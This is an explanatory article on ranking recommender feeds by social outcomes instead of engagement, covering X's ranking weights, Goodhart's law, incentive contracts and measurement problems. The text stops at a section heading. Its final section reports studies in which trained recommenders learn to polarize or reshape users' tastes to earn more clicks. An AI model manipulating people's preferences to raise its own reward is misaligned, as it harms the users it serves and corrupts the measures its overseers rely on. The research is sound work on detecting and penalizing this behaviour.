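# Rewarding recommender systems for measured social outcomes rather than engagement

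## How feeds are ranked, and where a social outcome could enter

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock to show to a particular person. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X and YouTube's home page, and they choose songs, news stories, products and job advertisements on many other services. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. Its central part is the ranker, which scores the candidate items and puts them in order.

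Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with people from seven major platforms. Engagement means recorded user reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Companies, regulators or researchers could instead judge a ranker by social outcomes, which are states of people or society that the ranker's own logs don't record. Examples include whether users found work, how satisfied they are with their lives, and how hostile they feel towards the other political side.

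Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings. GroupLens, which filtered Usenet discussion groups in the mid-1990s, collected ratings that users entered with one keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop, explains that designers turned to clicks and purchases because few users would rate everything they read or watched. Engagement also matters to the business, because a service with no engagement has no users. But people click on many things they do not value, which is why clickbait exists.

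In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that the big platforms optimize quantities that are easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. They imagined a system that would let users state a long-term goal, such as getting fit or getting into college, and would favor suggestions that served it. They estimated the stakes at a million quality-adjusted life years lost every year, assuming a 1% difference in well-being during time spent on feeds. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was weak.

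*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) describes how companies had already adjusted their recommenders towards goals such as diversity and well-being. Engineers typically identified a concept such as clickbait, built a labelled dataset, trained a model to recognize the concept, and then adjusted the recommender to show more or less of it. Companies did this one problem at a time, often after the problem had spread.

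### From candidates to a sorted feed

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidates. Fast, deliberately overbroad methods cut a stock of up to billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced posts through the code that X published in 2025 and put the number there at about 1,700, drawn partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers.

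A machine-learning model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for this viewer and each candidate, how likely each reaction is. X's 2025 code has 15 such predictions, among them a like, a reply and a repost. The ranker combines them into one number:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

In this formula, p₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u will have the first type of reaction to item i, such as liking it, and w₁ is the weight the company gives likes. Unwelcome reactions such as reports get negative weights. The ranker sorts the candidates by score, and further rules adjust the result. By default, X's 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps 0.5625 of its score. Other rules spread out posts by the same author and insert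 advertisements.

The weights determine which kinds of post rank highest, and companies have usually kept them private. In the 2025 release, all 30 weights defaulted to zero and the working values were missing, so Bekavac and Mayer could tell which reactions X predicted but not which ones it favoured. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that in August 2026 X published more of its code, including the parameters that weigh the signals, but withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict rule violations. A blog post on that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The trade journalist Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the same forty-to-one ratio between copying a link and liking.

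The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people did, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as many readers thought. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report, the post loses 0.234 points, about what a 47% chance of a like would add. The values also go out of date quickly. Mick, a user who follows the releases, recorded in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

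To see what a term from outside engagement can do, suppose a ranker must order two posts for one viewer. Post A mocks the other party's voters, and Post B explains how a ballot measure would affect bus fares. The company also asks a sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time, and a second model predicts how this viewer would answer.

| Term | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
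|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Share | 20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| **Engagement score** | | | **1.10** | | **0.75** |
| Would say "worth my time" | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| **Score with the survey term** | | | **1.70** | | **2.05** |

On engagement alone, A comes first, mostly because the viewer is more likely to reply to it. Adding the survey term puts B first, but only because the term's weight is greater than 1. B trails A by 0.35 points on engagement and leads by 0.35 on the survey prediction, so a weight of 1 would produce a tie and a smaller weight would leave A first. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by what users find worthwhile while giving the survey term too little weight to change the ranking much.

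### From signals to outcomes

A viewer's opinion of one post is still far from a social outcome, and there is a range of possible measurements between the two. Those nearer the social outcome generally capture what matters better, but they are also slower, rarer and harder to attribute to the ranker's choices.

Reactions to single items arrive within seconds or minutes. Stray, Halevy and colleagues say that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than anything surveys or paid raters can supply. Each reaction links one person to one post, so it is well suited to training a model. But it is a poor measure of value, because a furious reply and a grateful one both count as replies.

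Platforms can use survey questions about single items to ask users directly about an item's value. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did this. Few people see the question and fewer answer, so a model has to predict everyone else's reply. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Results also depend on wording, and "Does this post make you angry?" often gets a different answer from "Would this post make people angry?" An advantage of surveys is that a company can question a random sample of users, whereas a small group of very active users produces most of the likes.

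Other surveys ask about a person's whole experience. Meta, for example, has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation or nudity in the previous seven days. Each answer covers everything the person saw that week, so it can't be traced to a particular post. Ranking changes often affect these reports of specific experiences but, according to Cunningham and colleagues, seldom change general satisfaction with the platform enough to detect.

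A further step is to look at behaviour over weeks or months, such as whether people keep coming back or apply for the jobs they were shown. Platforms would like to know which weights in the ranking formula best keep users in the long run, but the workshop participants had no agreed method for finding out. Experiments can try only a few combinations of weights. Existing records cover many more, but people who comment a lot differ from people who do not in ways the records don't capture.

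The outcomes themselves come at the end of the chain. They include employment, well-being and affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other). Researchers usually have to collect these data outside the platform, from far fewer people, and wars, elections and the economy also affect the outcomes. One workshop participant's platform had concluded that "a narrow scope works". Protecting teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers is possible, but raising their general well-being is quite difficult.

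### Separating the ranker's effect from everything else

Suppose hostility between parties falls among a platform's users in the six months after a new ranker goes live. The ranker may have caused the drop, or the end of an election campaign may have. To find out, the company would need to know the counterfactual, which is how hostile the same people would have been over the same months under the old ranker. Nobody can observe that, because those people were using the new ranker during those months.

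A company can estimate a new ranker's effect with a randomized experiment, or A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the old ranker or the new one. With enough users, the two groups are similar on average in age, politics and habits, and both experience the same outside events, such as an election. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the ranker is the likely cause. Comparisons without random assignment are weaker. Partnership on AI mentions a method that the engineers' association IEEE advocates, which measures users' well-being before and after a product change and compares the difference with the change among non-users. However, people who stay off a platform may differ from those on it, and the two groups' moods can diverge for reasons unrelated to the product.

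Companies measure long-run effects with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old system for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. An effect can reverse over that time. Facebook kept one random group on a ranker with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

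Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people typically differ, so that readers can compare results from different scales. If people rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is one point, which moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A study needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 390 for an effect of 0.2 SD. Both figures come from the standard formula for group size, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect².

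A change to a ranker can have a large effect on society even when the measured difference between two groups of users is small. Many publishers adapt what they produce when a ranker changes. Both groups then read the adapted material, so comparing them does not measure the effect of that adaptation.

### Three points of entry

A social outcome can influence a ranker through the scores it gives items, the decision to launch a new version, or the company's income and legal duties.

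A term in the score, like the survey term in the example, affects every ranking decision. It needs a value for each viewer and each post at the moment of ranking, and an outcome such as next year's polarization can't provide one. The score therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the desired outcome. How well the term works depends on how closely the proxy tracks that outcome once the ranker starts selecting for the proxy.

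A social outcome could also enter at the launch decision, when engineers run the current ranker and a proposed version side by side and keep the one with the better results. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues list this decision among the ways to steer a recommender. The team measures the outcome in the people in each group, so no model has to predict it post by post. The outcome can be the target or a guardrail, which limits how much a change made for other reasons may worsen it. Launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, which is long enough to count clicks but too short for most attitudes to change. Some teams also have goals that they measure against a holdout over six to twelve months, which suits slow outcomes better.

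The rule for launching new versions can also constrain the ranking score. If a company launches only versions that raise the number of daily users, a survey term in the score will get whatever weight is compatible with that increase, regardless of why the engineers added it.

Payment and regulation apply to the company as a whole, which decides how to do the engineering. A public employment service could pay a job board for each person who finds and keeps a job, and a regulator could fine a platform whose measured effects are harmful. Current law is looser. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and public health, and lists recommender design as a factor. Outsiders who want to check the mitigation will soon find that information is missing. Bekavac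 and Mayer counted 13 places where X's running code depended on something missing from the 2025 release.

"Reward", in its broad sense, covers all three points of entry. A ranker is rewarded for an outcome whenever a better measured value moves an item up the feed, gets a version launched or earns the company money. A law that requires only a risk assessment does not create such a reward. In machine learning, "reward" has a narrower meaning, which is the number that a reinforcement-learning system learns to increase by trial and error. The usual prediction model has no such reward. It is trained to forecast likes accurately, not to cause them, and the feed favours likeable posts because it is sorted using those forecasts. Partnership on AI's workshop account suggests a system that would fit the narrow sense, in which a panel of users is paid to answer a question every day and reinforcement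 learning is used to find the feed that makes their answers more positive.

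## Why a rewarded measure drifts from the outcome it stands for

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote about the difficulty of steering an economy through its money supply. Central banks relied on past statistical relationships between the quantity of money and other variables, such as interest rates. Goodhart remarked that these relationships tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's law, though most people know it from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

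The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in 1976. He argued that the more a society bases decisions on an indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. In one of his examples, after President Nixon announced a crackdown on crime, police left some offences out of the records and moved others into less serious categories. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, had described the same problem in organizations in his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for instance, hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publishing.

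### Three causes of drift

When a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the outcome, choosing items by the proxy improves the outcome less than the scores suggest, even if nobody games the proxy. The highest scores partly reflect luck or something irrelevant to the outcome. In the simplest statistical case, an item 3 standard deviations (SD) above average on the proxy is expected to be only 3 × ρ SD above average on the outcome, where ρ is the correlation between them. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 for its survey predictions. At that correlation, a post 3 SD above average on the prediction would be expected to be 0.6 SD above average on the actual survey answer. Choosing by the prediction is still better than choosing at random, but a company that took the prediction at face value would overstate its success fivefold.

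Optimization can also lead a ranker to favor items for which the old correlation no longer holds. Time spent watching may track enjoyment fairly well among ordinary videos. But a ranker that searches millions of videos for the longest viewing times will turn up unusual ones, such as those that keep postponing a promised ending. The correlation was real in the old data, but that data included few such videos.

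Finally, the measure drifts because people act to raise it. Producers who learn that replies count will write posts that provoke replies. This can make a proxy unreliable even if it tracked the outcome perfectly before anyone was rewarded for it.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call these the regressional, extremal and adversarial variants. They add a causal variant, in which someone changes a quantity that correlates with the outcome but doesn't cause it. A pop-up that reminds users to press "like" will raise the number of likes without making any post better.

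A ranker can also distort its own data. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ordered by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead were easier to see, so they attracted more downloads and kept their lead. A song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality, measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly. The download counts partly reflected where the site had placed each song.

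### Paying for a measure that people can game

Economists study gaming as a contract between a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard model for jobs with several parts. The agent divides effort among the tasks at a personal cost. The principal cannot pay for effort directly, so the contract offers a fixed sum plus a rate b for each unit of a measure. The agent picks the efforts that maximize pay minus cost, and the principal sets the rate with that response in mind. The best contract maximizes their joint surplus:

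surplus = benefit − cost of effort − ½ · r · σ² · b²

The last term is the cost of an unpredictable income, where σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure and r is the agent's aversion to risk. The fixed sum doesn't appear, because it only moves money from one party to the other.

A simple case shows how gaming affects the best rate. A creator can put effort a into better content or effort g into gaming, such as begging for likes. Only better content has value, but the measure counts both equally, and it has no random error:

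- value = a
- measure = a + g
- cost = ½(a² + g²)

Ideally the creator would choose a = 1 and g = 0. Another unit of effort on content is always worth 1, while its cost rises with the effort already spent and reaches 1 at a = 1. The ideal surplus is therefore 1 − ½ = ½.

Under the contract, the creator maximizes b(a + g) − ½(a² + g²), which gives a = b and g = b. The surplus is b − b².

| Rate b | Better content | Gaming | Measure | Cost | Surplus |
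|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | **¼** |
| ¾ | ¾ | ¾ | 1½ | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **0** |

Paying 1 per unit produces the ideal amount of good content, but the creator puts just as much effort into gaming the measure, and that wasted effort cancels out the whole surplus. The best rate is ½, which yields half the ideal surplus. A company that watched only the measure would wrongly conclude that 1 is the better rate, because raising the rate from ½ to 1 doubles the measure.

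*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterizes performance measures by their distortion and their risk. The measure in the case above has no risk, but it is distorted because effort spent on gaming raises it without raising value. This distortion alone is enough to make a weak incentive best.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that offering no incentive can be best. Their example is a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless to the owner if the builder neglects the unmeasured part completely, and that the builder can shift attention freely between speed and the unmeasured part. With any bonus for speed, the builder would attend only to speed, so a fixed fee is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The result also assumes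 that the builder will do some work willingly without a bonus. That may be true of a local historian who posts old photographs, but it is hardly true of a spam operation that posts only for reach.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that, besides adjusting the rate, a principal can restrict an agent's competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, or split work between people to keep measurable tasks apart from unmeasurable ones. In the worked case, a platform that could fully ban the gaming could return to a rate of 1 and obtain the full surplus of ½.

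### Users who watch more than they want to

A rewarded measure can drift from its outcome even when nobody games it and the platform doesn't put profit first. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest emptying a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

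The user in their model has two decision-makers inside. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The model's name for p is "moreishness". System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. It gets an average value v from each item, but after each item there is only a probability q that it still wants more. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. Once System 2 has had enough, the user gains nothing further but stays until an item fails to appeal to System 1. This gives two formulas:

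expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness raises the number of items a user consumes and lowers their utility. If expected utility is negative, System 2 keeps the user off the platform altogether. The table shows two examples with W = 1 and q = ½. In the first, each item is worth 3 regardless of how moreish it is. In the second, value rises with moreishness, at 3 + 2p per item.

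| Moreishness p | Items per visit, if the user comes | Utility, value fixed at 3 | Utility, value 3 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | stays away | 0.2 |

With value fixed, engagement peaks at p = 0.8, where the user gets nothing from the visit. Beyond that point, the user quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. In the other example, utility first rises with engagement and then falls, which illustrates the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Moving from 2 items per visit to 3 lowers utility by 1 in one example and raises it by 1 in the other, but the platform sees the same change in visit length.

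In this model, the content that maximizes engagement can differ from the content that is best for users for only two reasons. Either the engaging content is more moreish, or it holds System 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement does users little harm. A service for online courses might come close to meeting these conditions, though an endless feed of short clips probably doesn't.

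The model has limited application to real feeds because it treats items as independent draws and assumes that content doesn't adapt during a visit. The size of the loss also depends on a philosophical choice about whether impulsive enjoyment has some value of its own. Someone who thinks it does would count the later part of a visit as less of a waste.

### What a click leaves out

Users can also be worse off even when they always choose what is best for them. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study a platform that recommends two items at each visit. The user takes the better one or neither. Engagement measures whether the user took an item, and utility is how much the user valued the choice.

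In a model that Besbes and colleagues analyze, a platform can show "popular" items, which everyone likes moderately, or "niche" items. A fraction p of users value niche items at (1 − p)/p and everyone else values them at −1, so their average value is zero. Values also vary randomly from item to item. They prove that when p is small enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items, so it never learns which users would have loved them.

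The alternative policy starts by showing one item of each type. It updates its estimate of the user's taste after each choice and switches to popular items if the evidence counts against the niche type. When popular items have a value of 1 and the platform values the next visit at 99% of the current one, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. A platform that values only the current visit would lose 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility. The engagement loss is smaller for a platform that values future visits because the testing soon ends for most users.

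The 53.4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the fewer users like niche items, the more those users value them. If 1% of users like niche items, the formula sets their value to those users at 99, compared with 1 for popular items. If 0.1% do, the value is 999. The group therefore adds about 1 unit to average utility however small it is. Showing only popular items yields about 1.86 units per visit, so nearly the whole gain comes from this group. A yes-or-no measure such as a click hardly reflects that gain. For one of these users at the 1% setting, switching from two popular items to a mixed pair raises the chance of a click from 84% to almost 100%, while expected utility rises from about 1.9 to about 99.

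Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests with less extreme distributions and a platform that didn't know users' valuations in advance. Under a simple rule, the platform showed each user mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then only the type that the user had chosen more often. Engagement and utility conflicted only when few enough users liked niche items. In those cases, a very patient platform still gained a lot of utility for a tiny loss of engagement. So the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The platform improved utility by experimenting with what it showed users, without ever measuring utility.

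### Weighting signals by value, noise and ease of gaming

The weights in a ranking score offer a chance to correct for the faults of each signal. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model two producers who compete for the top place in one user's feed. One item is more valuable to the user than the other, and "value" means what the user would think on reflection. Each signal has three properties:

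- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more the user engages in that behaviour with the better item than with the worse one.
- **Variance** is the size of the random error in the platform's prediction of the behaviour.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how costly it is for a producer to manipulate the behaviour.

When the errors in different signals are independent, the better item ranks first most often if each signal's weight is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?" differ by 4 units between the better and the worse post, but each prediction has an error variance of 8 because few users answer the survey. Predicted likes differ by only 1 unit, with an error variance of 1. The survey signal should then get a weight of 4/8 = 0.5 and likes a weight of 1/1 = 1. These weights rank the better post first 89% of the time,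 compared with 86% for weighting by value-faithfulness alone (4 to 1) and 84% for using only the survey signal. A company that takes its survey seriously may therefore still give it a small weight.

The same formula can give more weight to the signals that critics of engagement distrust. Lerman argues, without a formal model, that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so systems that learn from behaviour come to rely on them. In the model of Milli and colleagues, a signal that is easier to predict rightly gets a higher weight, as long as it separates good items from bad ones at all. Better survey data would lower the variance of the signal from considered judgments and shift weight towards it.

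How easy a signal is to manipulate does not affect which weights are best for the user. The two producers find each signal equally hard to manipulate and compete for the same place, so in equilibrium they put equal effort into gaming and their efforts cancel out. The better item wins as often as it would without gaming. The producers are worse off, because each has to spend effort just to keep up, and they would do better if the platform favoured signals that are hard to manipulate.

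This surprising result depends on strong assumptions. The value of each item is fixed, so producers can't improve it in response to the weights, and gaming never takes time away from improving it, as it would in Holmstrom and Milgrom's renovation example. Milli and colleagues note that the result would fail if effort improved quality. It would also fail if one producer could game more easily than the other, because their efforts would no longer cancel. An account network that buys thousands of likes has this advantage over a hobbyist, so a platform has good reason to care about manipulation even if it cares only about users.

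Milli and colleagues tested their formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, from a dataset of about 70 million web addresses. They weighted six reactions, from "like" to "angry", and used "love" as the measure of value, so a reaction's value-faithfulness was its correlation with "love". Each month they estimated the weights and used them to rank the next month's widely viewed links. They compared these weights with a version that ignored variance and with Facebook's reported weights, which counted every other reaction five times as much as a like. Their weights did best on the love-based measure, and the links they ranked highest also contained less misinformation and came from better news sites.

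The gain in "value" is weak evidence, since Milli and colleagues built that measure from reactions too. The gains in accuracy and quality are more persuasive because those measures come from fact-checkers and expert ratings of websites, neither of which entered the weights. But the test re-ranked old data, so publishers had no chance to start writing for "love" reactions, and the test can't show how long the improvement would last.

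### Does measuring the outcome itself help?

An outcome such as employment is much harder to fake than a like, and the worked case can show how much surplus this adds. If one unit of gaming adds k units to the measure instead of 1, and the cost of risk is included again, with R standing for r · σ², the best rate becomes 1/(1 + k² + R) and the surplus is half of that.

| Measure | k | R | Best rate | Surplus |
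|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts gaming in full, no noise | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half as responsive to gaming, no noise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Impossible to game, no noise | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Impossible to game, moderate noise | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Impossible to game, heavy noise | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Halving the effect of gaming recovers most of the lost surplus, so a measure that is harder to fake is worth using even if it isn't perfect. But social outcomes are also noisy, because many things besides the ranker affect them. With R = 1, an outcome that nobody can game does no better than the fully gameable measure, and with R = 3 it does worse. The comparison depends on who bears the risk. A large company with many contracts may be nearly indifferent to risk, which makes R small, whereas an individual creator could lose a month's income because a factory closed.

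An outcome can also be genuine and still be the wrong thing to reward. Suppose a public agency pays a job board for each user who finds work. Of every 100 graduates, 80 would find a job without the board and 85 would with it. Of every 100 long-term unemployed people, 20 would find a job without it and 40 would with it. For the same number of users, the board earns more than twice as much from graduates, although it helps four times as many of the long-term unemployed. Providers under real contracts have responded to this kind of incentive. The agency could remove the problem by paying only for the additional jobs that result from the board, but it would then have to estimate how many users would have found work anyway.

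Rewarding a measure can also harm outcomes that it omits. A ranker rewarded for reducing hostility between parties could stop showing political posts. That might reduce hostility, but it might also reduce users' knowledge of the candidates in the next election. Holmstrom and Milgrom's renovation result applies here in its original form. If an omitted outcome is essential and competes with the measured one, a strong reward can be worse than none.

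How much of this matters depends on where the outcome enters the system. The ranking score can only use a proxy, with all its weaknesses. The weighting formula of Milli and colleagues would also give a year-ahead outcome very little weight if models could barely predict it. When a company decides whether to launch a change, it can compare measured outcomes, and individual producers have little influence on the result. But picking the best of many versions can still mislead the company. If a team tests 40 new versions that have no real effect, about one will show a significant improvement by chance at the usual 5% level. A second experiment on the winning version would usually expose the error.

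A company could also measure outcomes without rewarding them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. The company can keep using its plentiful behavioural data where the two rise together, but should rely on engagement less where they don't. Nobody's reach or bonus depends on the survey, so there is less reason to game it. The drawback is that someone has to act on a bad result, even though doing so may reduce the engagement that brings in money.

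In all the recommender models in this section, users' tastes are fixed. If tastes can change, a ranker can also raise a satisfaction score or lower a hostility score by changing the tastes of the people who answer the questions.

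## Models of recommenders that change the people they are scored on

When a ranker raises users' satisfaction by changing their tastes, even a randomized experiment will count the change as a success.

Suppose 60 of a video service's 100 users prefer documentaries and 40 prefer celebrity clips. The service has many good clips but few good documentaries, so clip fans rate their feeds 8 out of 10 and documentary fans rate theirs 5. The engineers test three new rankers.

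| Ranker | Documentary fans | Clip fans | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 at 5 | 40 at 8 | 6.2 |
| Finds better documentaries | 60 at 6 | 40 at 8 | 6.8 |
| Turns 20 documentary fans into clip fans | 40 at 5 | 60 at 8 | 6.8 |
| Drives 33 documentary fans away | 27 at 5 | 40 at 8 | 6.8 |

A randomized experiment would show the same gain of 0.6 for all three. Random assignment establishes that the new ranker caused the gain, but not how. The engineers could detect the ranker that drives people away by surveying everyone they assigned to it, including those who left. That survey would not detect the ranker that converts people, because the converts really are more satisfied than before.

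### How a recommender comes to change its users

A recommender can learn to change its users without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender's inputs are its users, who may develop new interests or leave. Often an algorithm could score better by causing such a shift but never learns to, because its training counts only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive and show that a different training method can lead the algorithm to act on it, even if the reward stays the same.

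Krueger and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a repeated game. In each round an agent can defect, which earns it half a point more immediately, or cooperate, which earns it a full point more in the next round. Training rewards only the current round, so the agent should defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, agents in large populations often cooperated. Cooperation counts as a failure because it represents a recommender that gives up immediate reward to change its users and score higher later.

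Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article a reader would click, and population-based training selected the most accurate networks. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

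As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that if an agent changed its users, a competitor would get the benefit. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. On the news site, it did not noticeably reduce the drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the news site because the copies become different from one another, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next.

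A platform's launch process somewhat resembles population-based training. Each model may be optimized only for the next click, but engineers who test many versions for weeks and keep the highest-scoring ones can select a model that scored well by changing the users in its test group.

Reinforcement learning can train a recommender to plan ahead, maximizing clicks over a whole series of recommendations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say that such a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that it would not make if its choices did not affect the user's later preferences.

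The simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles in turn, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earned a reward for every click. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking an article from either of the other sources. Every article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a ceiling of 75%. Without that effect, the recommender would do best by showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles, for an average of 12 clicks. But if, say, eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the ceiling, showing those first and then 22 left-wing articles would yield an average of 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

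The trained recommender learned to polarize users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their leanings, then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not try to shift centrists, on whom polarization didn't work. It also used the strategy on users it had not been trained on.

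A crude rule earned rewards similar to those of Kasirzadeh and Evans's algorithm. It recommended articles at random for the first ten, then stayed with the source that had done best. The strategy of polarizing users therefore brought little extra engagement, but the algorithm learned it every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They did not test a penalty for it.

### Penalizing the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated recommender that can change its users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item produces more engagement the better it matches that taste. Users gradually adopt tastes that suit what the feed offers. They also choose less erratically with some tastes than with others, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users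 toward those tastes.

The ordinary reward is total engagement. The penalized version values each chosen item three times, with equal weight:

- by the user's taste at that moment
- by the taste the user started with
- by the taste the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, which Carroll and colleagues call the "natural" shift

In the video service example, suppose the 20 converts would originally have rated the clips at 3. The feed that converted them then averages only 5.8 by users' original tastes, below the current ranker's 6.2. The ranker that finds better documentaries still scores 6.8.

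In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that planned ahead with recommenders that considered only the next choice.

| Recommender | By current taste (engagement) | By initial taste | By "natural" taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
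| Plans ahead, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized recommender that plans ahead would win an experiment scored on engagement, but the items its users chose had a value of about zero when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty raised that value to 6.21 and kept users closer to both reference points. It also lowered engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as a slight loss, though a company probably would not. The penalized recommender's higher sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximize that sum.

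Companies cannot observe their users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of simulated users' choices to infer those users' tastes and predict how a new recommender would change them. The network's estimates ranked the recommenders in the right order but were too high for the harmful ones. For an unpenalized recommender trained on these predicted users, the estimated sum was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36. An auditor could use such estimates to compare two recommenders, but a harmful one might still pass a fixed threshold.

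### Toy societies and simulated audiences

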